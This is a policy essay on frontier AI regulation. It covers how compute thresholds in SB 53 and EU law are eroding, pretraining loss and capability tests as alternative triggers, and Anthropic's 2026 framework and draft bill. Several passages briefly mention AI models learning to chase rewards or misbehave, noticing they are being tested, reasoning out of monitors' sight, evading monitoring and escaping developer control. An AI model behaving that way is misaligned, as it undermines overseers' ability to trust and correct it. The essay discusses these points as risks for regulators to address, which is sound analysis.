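A capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would therefore take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two, which is below both California's threshold and the European one. After about 15 months, developers could train an equally dangerous model while staying below the European threshold.

A developer can also get a more capable model without using a larger training run. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, then after two years a run of 10^26 operations would produce a model that would once have taken 3.6 × 10^27. This helps explain how a company can advance the frontier without crossing the threshold.

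The calculation probably overstates how quickly small developers benefit. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a new design makes a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. If the efficiency of smaller runs grew threefold a year instead of sixfold, the capability that takes 10^26 operations today would still take 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, just above the European threshold. It would fall below that threshold a few weeks later, so slower progress would only delay the problem.

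### Capability from later stages

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), pretraining took roughly 99 per cent of training compute when legislators first adopted compute thresholds. By mid-2025, observers estimated that the stages after pretraining took 10 to 20 per cent.

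This modest amount of extra computation had a large effect. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It did much better than other leading models at mathematics and programming. A far smaller version, o1-mini, also outperformed many frontier models at these tasks, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but the timing alone doesn't show how much of it came from reinforcement learning.

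SB 53 counts operations used in reinforcement learning the same as any other training operations. If Alder pretrains Heron with 6 × 10^25 operations and adds 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 7 × 10^25, which is still below the law's threshold of 10^26. Heron's legal position is therefore unchanged, even though the model may have become far better at finding security flaws.

A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Suppose Alder uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a large model, has it generate millions of worked solutions, and trains a small model on them with 5 × 10^24 operations. The small model acquires some of the large one's skill with a sixtieth of the computation. California's count covers a model's original training run and later modifications, so it probably excludes the operations used to train the large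 model. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the related question of whether a count should include the computation used to produce artificial training data.

Distillation is less of a problem for a law that aims to catch new dangers early, because somebody has to train the strong model first, and that model may be above the compute threshold. It matters more for a law that aims to control a dangerous capability wherever it appears. A company that trains on a rival's outputs could release a capable model without crossing the threshold itself.

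Capability can also increase after training has ended. A model that reasons for longer, or tries a problem many times, often does better. Say that Heron solves a hard programming task in 10 per cent of attempts, that the attempts are independent, and that a user can recognise a correct solution. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

so the user can raise the success rate from 10 to 88 per cent by paying for 20 attempts. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations when a model answers once might need only 10^24 when it can use much more computation to answer. None of the threshold regimes the paper examined attaches duties to this computation. Software that gives a model tools and memory can increase its capabilities further, and another company may add that software long after the developer has reported its training figure.

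Training operations are also becoming harder to count. Training runs often fail and resume from an earlier saved version. If Alder completes a run of 8 × 10^25 operations but had to repeat 3 × 10^25 of them after a failure, it stays below the American threshold unless the repeated work counts, which would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask how to treat a model that keeps learning while customers use it, and a small model designed through a larger model's automated research. Legislators could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, and companies would have a reason to plan their training to stay just below the threshold.

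Laws based on the scale of pretraining have stopped fitting the technology because developers learned to get more from each computing operation. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned of this mismatch, partly because pretraining seemed to be running out of useful data, but OpenAI's pretraining results then improved much faster in 2026 than before.

### What the disclosure means under SB 53

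Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer with a single training run above 10^26 operations, even if all its other models used less compute. Anthropic evidently considers itself covered, since it publishes a compliance document for SB 53.

Most of the duties nevertheless concern frontier models. The table shows which would apply to a new model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations if its developer had revenue above $500 million.

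| SB 53 duty | Developer has also trained a model above 10^26 | Developer has never done so |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes, but the framework need not cover this model | No |
| Publish a report on releasing this model | No | No |
| Report a critical safety incident involving this model | No | No |
| Protect employees who report a catastrophic risk from this model | Yes | No |

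California did not require a release report or an incident report for most of the Claude models released in 2026, although Anthropic was subject to the law. Anthropic can publish the same information voluntarily, but a regulator cannot fine it for an omission. According to IT之家, McCandlish cited an incident connected with Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as an example of what a threshold of 10^26 operations alone had failed to cover. New York and Illinois define frontier models as California does, so their laws will have much the same gap.

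If Kaplan is right that a developer could stay at the frontier with smaller training runs, a new company with efficient methods could sell one of the world's best models and have no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue. An older rival would still count as a frontier developer because of a large model it had trained years before, even if it no longer offered that model.

European law is less exposed to this problem, because its threshold is lower and the Commission can designate models below it. But Caputo expected officials to treat the threshold more like a firm cutoff than the word "presumption" suggests, because they have limited staff and need some way to choose which models to examine.

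### Too many models as well as too few

A fixed compute threshold also covers more and more models that are not at the frontier, because more companies can afford a training run of a given size as computing gets cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this would spread regulators' limited expertise over too many models and burden companies that pose no unusual danger.

Epoch AI counted 33 models that crossed the European threshold between March 2023 and June 2025, or about 1.2 a month. At that rate, the total would pass 80 by the end of 2028. This simple extrapolation would be too low if falling costs let more developers train such models. It could be too high if companies used better algorithms to train smaller models instead of more capable ones.

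The number of developers matters more for the burden on industry, and it was only 12 in June 2025. In October 2026, Sacks predicted that a bill with a threshold of 10^25 would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). For that to happen, far more companies would have to train large models, which is more plausible in the distant future than in the next few years. Even then, a revenue condition would exempt most start-ups.

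A compute threshold can cover weaker models and miss more capable ones at the same time. Grok 3 reached 10^26 operations in February 2025. More than a year later, Anthropic advanced the frontier with models that stayed below that figure. A lower threshold would cover those models, but also many older and weaker ones. A higher threshold would exclude some of the weaker models but miss more of the efficient ones.

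### Measuring how well a model predicts text

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure closer to capability in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommended that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token the probability p, its loss at that point is

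−ln p

The loss for the whole text is the average of the losses on its tokens, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so that model would have a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

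Pachocki suggested that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He expected new transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best unreleased model in November had a loss of 0.732. If the lowest loss kept falling at the recent rate, it would reach 0.70 in about eleven weeks and 0.68 in about four months, so developers would have little time to negotiate a limit in that range.

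Pretraining loss has an advantage over compute because it improves when a developer finds a better algorithm. For this reason, a METR commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought it a better direction than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right measure for pacing. Pretraining loss also summarises broad ability in one number, and a developer can measure it before starting reinforcement learning.

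Pretraining loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan said that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

OpenAI's own models show the difficulty more sharply. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, gives both sets of figures.

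| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. This objection does not depend on comparing the two companies' models, since the Sonnet figures cover only Anthropic's and the table covers only OpenAI's. Comparisons between the companies need care because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in public ones.

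Companies also cannot compare their losses directly. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic divides words into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 2. If one company splits the word into two tokens and the other into four, their losses per token are 1 and 0.5. Measuring the loss per character would remove this distortion, but the companies would still have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

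Kaplan also worries about manipulation, because a limit based on pretraining loss gives a company a reason to make its model look worse. The company could, for example, change how it ends pretraining or use a different training objective, then recover the lost performance during reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so the company would lose almost nothing by raising it. To get a low score on a test of the finished model, however, it would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the test.

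A limit on pretraining could also push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan thinks is more dangerous. Mistakes in how a company rewards a model can teach it to chase scores or misbehave. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models that went through the later stages of training together, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan acknowledges that this is weak evidence, because Fable was also the most likely to notice it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger pretraining lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down where people can monitor it.

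Pachocki's proposal allows for "other measurements", so Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit based on loss alone. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also test the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This approach fits into a wider plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slowing frontier development. A combination of measures is harder to game, but developers would still have to decide what result on each measure should trigger a duty.

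### Testing capability directly

A law could cover models based only on tests of what they can do after training. This would avoid most of the errors described so far, since a test can detect a capability whether it came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or distillation. But a regulator would have to test every model to find out which ones the law covers.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay written soon after the veto of SB 1047, argues that requiring dangerous-capability evaluations for every model, regardless of training compute, would ruin many start-ups. If a full set of evaluations cost $500,000, it would add 0.5% to the costs of a company that spent $100 million on training, but double the costs of one that spent $500,000. Nearly all of the thousands of tests would also be wasted, because most small models have no chance of showing dangerous capabilities.

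Cheaper general tests exist, but they become less useful for telling models apart as scores rise. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a widely used set of questions on many academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent on it in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 per cent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't learned the test's answers can't score much above 93 per cent. A threshold of 90 per cent would have briefly separated leading models from the rest, then included nearly all of them.

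Epoch AI's capability index avoids this by combining many tests. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together, so researchers can add harder tests as models improve. But there is no agreed version of such an index. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the research group, Anthropic built its internal index from the same method and added hundreds of mostly private tests. The two indexes overlap too little for anyone to compare their scores directly, so a legal threshold of 150 points would represent a different level of capability on each.

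The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from about 151.5 to 158.4. If a law set its threshold at 155, nobody could tell with confidence whether the model had crossed it. A high general score also does not establish that a model can help with a biological weapon, the kind of danger these laws address.

A law could instead name a dangerous property, such as a persistent tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can do this yet, because researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. They also think a main purpose of frontier regulation is gathering this evidence. A law that applied only after a model was proven dangerous would take effect too late to help gather it.

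### Covering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to regulate large developers as organisations, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. The law would cover a company when, for example, its yearly spending on AI research and development passed a certain amount, whatever the size of its models. They estimated in 2025 that only five to ten American firms were developing frontier systems.

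Suppose a company called Alder spends $3 billion a year on AI research but never uses more than 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model. It would have no duties as a frontier developer under SB 53 or the proposed FRONTIER Act, because it has never crossed their compute threshold. A rule based on spending alone would cover Alder, and regulators could then ask about all of its models, its protection of secret algorithms and the risk of an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

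Kaplan's disclosure makes this proposal more attractive. He still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies use huge amounts of it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. A company can therefore need enormous resources to discover efficient methods, then use relatively few operations to train the final model. Its total spending would be a better measure of its position at the frontier than the size of that final training run.

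A rule based on spending would still miss a small company that distilled a dangerous model or copied published methods cheaply. It would also cover a company that spent heavily on research with poor results, although such a company could easily afford the burden. Accountants would have to separate AI research from ordinary software work, and a firm near the threshold could classify its costs so that it stays below. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want company-based rules to replace every other kind of regulation, and a law on particular harmful uses could cover some of the cases their trigger would miss.

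### Keeping compute as a first filter

Compute thresholds are most defensible as a first filter, which is also the role Koessler and colleagues give them. In the two-stage system that Transformer describes, developers test every model above the threshold, and regulators restrict only those that prove dangerous. The developer of a large but harmless model would then pay for testing but face no further limits.

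Compute suits the first stage because a company can estimate it before training. The number of users and a model's effects become known only after release, when a dangerous model may already have done harm. Transformer also argues that secret evasion is unlikely, since few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and lie to the government about it. That argument is weaker for a company that can train a frontier model with less compute, because the company can stay below the threshold without lying.

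As of 2024, the leading models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, and the case for using compute as a filter relied on that pattern continuing. Missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, because the second stage corrects false alarms but covers only the models that the filter selects. A threshold of 10^26 is now a poor filter because it misses models that helped to advance the frontier. The European threshold of 10^25 is better for now. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, legislators would have to lower that threshold to about 1.7 × 10^24 after one year to keep covering the same capability, which would bring many more small developers under the law.

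Combining conditions would avoid such steep reductions. A law could require tests if a model's training exceeded 10^25 operations or if its developer spent more than a set amount on AI research. The spending condition would cover efficient models from the richest laboratories, and the compute condition would cover unusually large training runs by anyone else. Transformer also suggests covering any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold, as versions of SB 1047 did, though it concedes that this is "a bit of a fudge". Developers would have to run some tests to learn whether this clause applied to them, but they could start with cheap, general tests, and most start-ups' models would score too low to need more.

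## How developers use thresholds to seek different treatment

A safety rule that treats all developers identically can favour larger ones, because they spend a smaller share of their revenue on compliance. Suppose that testing, reporting and outside review cost every developer $5 million a year. A firm with annual revenue of $50 million would spend 10 per cent of it on compliance, while a firm with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05 per cent.

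Exempting firms with revenue up to $500 million removes that disadvantage but creates a jump in compliance costs at the threshold. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, has revenue of $490 million and keeps 20 per cent of any extra revenue as profit. If it grows to $501 million, it gains $2.2 million in profit but takes on $5 million in compliance costs, which leaves it $2.8 million worse off. It breaks even only at $515 million. Unless Alder expects to grow well past that figure, it has a reason to turn customers away or delay a sale until the next year.

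The jump matters less in a fast-growing industry like AI. If Alder expected its revenue to double, it would gain $98 million in profit and have little reason to stop growing to save $5 million. Legislators can also phase in duties, as the FRONTIER Act does with its tiers, although each tier still creates a smaller jump.

### Who gains from a rule

Economists who study regulatory capture often begin with uneven stakes. Suppose a clause in a bill is worth $50 million a year to one company and costs each of 100 million households 60 cents. The households lose $60 million in total, more than the company gains, but each loses too little to hire a lobbyist. The company does hire one, and it can also give officials technical knowledge and draft text that they would struggle to get elsewhere.

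A rule can be good even if a company profits from it. Economists use the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for people who support the same rule for different reasons. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, while bootleggers liked the bans because they shut legal competitors on Sundays. Who profits from a ban doesn't determine whether it reduces drinking. A single AI company can have both kinds of motive if its researchers fear a catastrophe and its managers notice that a rule would slow a rival.

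Large developers may gain more from burdening each other than from burdening start-ups. Suppose Alder already pays for outside tests that delay each release by six weeks, while Birch, an equally large rival, releases its models at once. A law requiring the tests would add no expense or delay for Alder, but Birch would lose its six-week advantage. In its statement on complying with SB 53, Anthropic praised the law for formalising practices "that responsible labs already voluntarily follow" and for preventing companies from quietly abandoning them as competition intensifies. That is a good reason to want the law if the practices make people safer, but a company in Alder's position would also want it for commercial reasons.

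### Four kinds of request

Developers have asked lawmakers to limit frontier rules to the largest companies. Anthropic's 2025 proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, called for exempting smaller developers and suggested cutoffs on the order of $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion in annual spending on research and development or capital equipment. Anthropic invited start-ups to comment on the figures. A company that makes this kind of request gives up any advantage it would have had over small firms under a uniform rule.

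A developer can also ask for a threshold that spares its own models. OpenAI's leaders did this in May 2023 when they proposed an international authority with a threshold that would have exempted everything OpenAI then sold. A company that already complies with one law can seek a similar result by asking a second government to accept that compliance. California's SB 53 allows this for incident reporting under approved federal rules. Accepting compliance with another law avoids duplicate work when the two sets of duties match, but it lowers the standard when the accepted rules are weaker.

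Companies have a reason to ask for federal duties if the federal law would also preempt, or displace, state laws on the same matter. If 20 states each passed a frontier law that cost a company $1 million a year to follow, replacing them with a federal law that cost $5 million a year would save it $15 million a year. For the largest developers, the content of future state laws probably matters more than the paperwork, because a state could require something much more expensive than a report. Lawmakers have proposed trading federal duties for preemption. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a bipartisan draft of June 2026 combined duties on large developers with a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models".

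OpenAI published its own plan for a federal framework that month. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the plan's central idea as a "reverse federalism" that turns recent and pending state laws into national ones. A national version of a state law adds few duties for a company that already follows the state law. It appeals to the company mainly because it offers a single set of rules to follow, especially if Congress also stops the states from adding more.

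The most valuable request may be for a legal benefit that only covered firms receive, such as protection from lawsuits. Suppose Alder has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing damage for which courts would order it to pay $1 billion, an expected liability of $10 million a year. If complying with a safety regime cost $5 million a year and removed that liability, Alder would gain an average of $5 million a year by being regulated. A smaller rival below the threshold would save the compliance cost but remain exposed to lawsuits. The incentive at the threshold would reverse, and a firm with $490 million in revenue would want to pass $500 million. An exemption from antitrust law, which might let competitors agree to slow down together, would also be worth more to companies inside the agreement than to those outside it.

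### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed to cover only developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Because the second condition uses the word "or", the rule would cover a laboratory with huge spending and no sales. The FRONTIER Act's fuller duties would not apply to such a laboratory. The compute threshold is also a tenth of the one in the American state laws. Kaplan says Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations, so the threshold it proposed may cover many of its own models that the state laws do not.

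The revenue figure is five times higher than the example Anthropic gave in 2025. A developer with $200 million in revenue and modest research spending would have been covered under the earlier figure but would be exempt under the new one. The new figure also counts only revenue from AI, so a bank with $40 billion in revenue and a small AI business might be exempt, though California would count all its revenue. Companies that use AI to improve another product could dispute how much of their revenue comes from AI. An advertising firm, for example, could claim that little of its income does, though its research spending might still bring it above the threshold.

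Covered developers would have to test their models for risks involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a safety framework, certify each year that they had followed it, and publish a risk report every six months. An independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report would publish a review, including an opinion on whether the redactions were justified. Fines would grow with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue. At a hypothetical rate of 1 per cent, a company with $10 billion in revenue would be fined $100 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

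Anthropic was less definite about stopping a dangerous model and offered legislators several options. An agency might act if a developer had skipped a required report, hired an unqualified evaluator or given the evaluator too little time. It might also act if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Remedies could range from fines to a ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go to court or forbid it to rely on its own assessment of risk.

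Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a firmer line in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published with the framework. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with releases "blocked or reversed" if models did not meet high safety standards. He argued that disclosure had been the right policy while the risks were uncertain, but that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had ended that period.

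The framework said Congress should preempt state law only if it passed a regime at least as strong as "the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, Congress should displace only state rules on the specific functions it had taken over, such as catastrophic-risk testing, and courts should resolve doubts in favour of the states. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's own summary of the framework, called this approach "surgical". The framework also rejected the liability shield described above, so compliance would give a company no immunity, safe harbour or presumption in its favour under state law.

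### The October draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026) reports that the 37-page draft never mentions Anthropic and that parts were unfinished, with an empty findings section and blanks for some penalties. But an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the connection, saying that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

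The draft kept the 10^25 threshold and a $500 million revenue test, and it required outside evaluations every 180 days. The argument was mostly about what would happen after an evaluator found something alarming.

Suppose an evaluator concludes that Alder's model Heron could help criminals shut down a hospital network. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the steps that follow. The evaluator has 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The department cannot stop Heron on its own authority, so it has to petition a federal court and make its own case. It must show that the risk is foreseeable and imminent, involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If the court agrees, it can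 suspend Heron for an initial 45 days.

"Imminent" could be the hardest part to prove. An evaluation can establish that Heron is able to help with an attack, but it provides little evidence of whether anyone is about to attempt one. Under one option in Anthropic's June framework, an agency could have acted because Alder had skipped an evaluation or because an assessment found a significant remaining risk. The draft took the framework's most cautious option.

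The FRONTIER Act also requires an imminent catastrophic risk before the government can suspend a model, and it uses nearly the same harm figures. The main difference is who has to go to court. Under that bill, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend Heron with a written finding, and Alder can then challenge the order. If the court took three weeks to decide, Heron would be off the market during that time. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a judge first, and Heron would stay on sale in the meantime.

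Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, sets out the fullest criticism. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, so a judge with no background in AI would have to assess the technical evidence independently. The court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use.

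Evaluators would not need a licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The developer would pay them a fee that could not depend on the result, but an evaluator who upset one client could still lose the next contract. Anthropic had warned about such "evaluator shopping" in June and suggested that an agency might rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The FRONTIER Act licenses the organisations that check the largest developers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it also requires a yearly federal report on whether auditors remain independent of the industry.

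The draft would have preempted state rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation, but not laws on matters such as child safety and civil rights. Hashim reports that it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act would not do. TechSpot reports that no other federal department or agency could have suspended a model either. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than under existing law.

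This limit on who could halt a model is a legal benefit of the kind described earlier. In June, Anthropic had ruled out a shield from lawsuits, and the draft left state liability law in place. But the draft would have assured a developer that only one department, in one court and under a demanding standard, could stop its most important product on these grounds.

The draft also did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Because states were barred from acting on the same matters, only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Anthropic's condition for preemption was a federal regime at least as strong as the best measures in its framework, and a bill without standards for evaluators hardly met that condition.

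Hashim found some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better rules on company security and ways of dealing with failed containment and automated AI research. But these govern what a developer does before an emergency, while the criticism concerned what the government could do once an emergency had begun.

### Anthropic's defence and its promise to revise

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics a few days later. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices that wanted to see Anthropic's ideas as legislation, and that the draft did not include everything the company would like in law.

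Cimino defended the harm figures by saying they came from California law, but accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. The defence is only partly convincing, because California uses the figures to help define the risks a developer must plan for, whereas the draft made them something the government had to prove before it could act. On the other side, Neely (2026) makes a fair point in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that setting a threshold for blocking a model does not mean smaller harms are acceptable. Lawsuits and ordinary criminal law would still apply to an attack that injured 49 people.

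Cimino and Mowshowitz disagreed about the role of the courts in halting models. Cimino argued that the power to halt models needs protection against abuse, and compared the procedure to those for urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz replied that those dangers are ordinary and mistakes can usually be corrected, and that under workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the other side. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

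Which of the two positions someone prefers depends partly on which mistake they think is worse. If officials wrongly suspend Heron for three weeks, Alder loses three weeks of sales and its customers lose a tool they rely on. If officials wrongly leave it running, the result could be an irreversible disaster. But a government that can suspend any model on its own finding can also threaten a company it dislikes, and the threat may work even if no court would have upheld the order. Hashim thinks the draft came from a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch" that was now focused on protecting itself. That would explain the draft without any plan to burden competitors, although the draft would still put the company's safety from government ahead of the government's power to protect the public.

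Cimino called the preemption language "not precise enough" and promised to revise it to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a laboratory can shut a model down. He also said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation somewhere, which would make preemption necessary to pass a federal law. Mowshowitz accepted that a company need not put everything it wants into a bill it circulates. But he thought it was a very bad sign that Anthropic had offered this one as a template, because the company seemed willing to settle for terms he found unacceptable.

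### The November principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five elements for frontier legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to control the pace of the frontier. Parekh (2026) explains several of them in *AI*. Developers would have to assess a model when they started training it or using it internally, without waiting for a release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model. The government could block a training run or a release through a defined administrative process, which Amodei wants in order to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

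The table compares the three proposals.

| Subject | June framework | October draft | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | An independent evaluator publishes a review; licensing suggested | Every 180 days; evaluators certify themselves | Government or licensed testers, plus evaluators embedded in the company |
| Stopping a model | Several options, including action by an agency or through a court | Commerce must persuade a federal court of an imminent catastrophic risk | Government can block a release or a training run |
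| State law | Preempted only by a very strong federal regime, and narrowly | Preempted on disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation | Federal law mainly a minimum, which states can exceed in most areas |
| Liability | Compliance gives no protection | State liability law remains | Compliance gives no protection |

Just over six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive was asking for much stronger powers than the draft contained. The criticism may have changed the company's mind. Cimino had also said in October that some of the ideas were too new to put into legislative language. The change may also have been political, since the Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the meantime, and Parekh thinks a federal minimum that leaves state laws in place will suit the new Congress better. The public record does not show which of these mattered most. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario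 Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the essay met with "a chilly reception" outside the company.

In September Amodei suggested pacing either by limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research or by blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security. He now favours capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer.

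The choice of method affects which company gains. Suppose Alder is six months ahead of Birch and a law halves everyone's speed. Birch will now need a year to reach Alder's current level, so Alder's lead has doubled in calendar time. A fixed ceiling on capability has the opposite effect, because Alder reaches it first and has to wait while Birch catches up. Under the method Amodei prefers, Alder would wait only until its safeguards were good enough. The company with the best safeguards would gain most, and Anthropic, which had the highest score in SaferAI's comparison of safety frameworks, may expect to be that company. Anthropic would also avoid a limit on the computing power it uses for research.

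### The plans of Altman and Hassabis

Anthropic's rivals asked for some of the same things. By mid-July 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all published plans within a five-week span. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. All three also wanted the United States to lead, and limited their plans to the small class of the most powerful models.

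Agreement among competitors makes it less likely that the plans were designed to favor one of them, but the plans could still favor all of them over everyone else. A single certifying body would suit companies that already have testing teams and regular contact with officials, and one set of national rules would spare them from negotiating with each state.

Anthropic and OpenAI differed over how much power the government should have. Amodei's proposed aviation-style agency could block a release outright. The companies still differed on 30 November, when Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. Parekh reports that Altman and Brockman wanted shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with the limits rising only as safeguards were shown to work. But they named no role for government and no means of enforcement. Without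 enforcement, the limits would restrain only the companies that chose to follow them, and a careful company could lose ground to its less careful competitors.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic is accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture for supporting regulation. David Sacks objected that the October draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The draft's revenue test makes that doubtful, but critics of the large developers can make a stronger case.

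A challenger that has just reached $510 million in revenue would spend about 1 per cent of it on a $5 million compliance programme, twenty times the share paid by a company with revenue of $10 billion. The exemption ends at about the size where a firm might begin to threaten the market leaders. Investors may value a growing firm less if it is about to become subject to regulation. The challenger would then have to meet standards modelled on practices that its larger rivals developed at their own pace.

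Developers that publish their models' weights also complain that a threshold that looks neutral between open and closed models could rule out their way of doing business. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer cannot monitor every user or withdraw the model. Several duties in Anthropic's framework depend on the company keeping control of its model. These include running a security programme to protect the weights and, in extreme cases, obeying orders to restrict access to a model already in use. An open developer cannot obey such an order, whereas a company that sells access through its own servers can do so in minutes.

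The framework would also set up channels for covered developers to tell the government and each other about attempts to copy their models through distillation. Distillation can spread dangerous capabilities to people who will not safeguard them. It also lets competitors build cheaper products, so a duty to detect and report it protects leading developers' income as well as the public.

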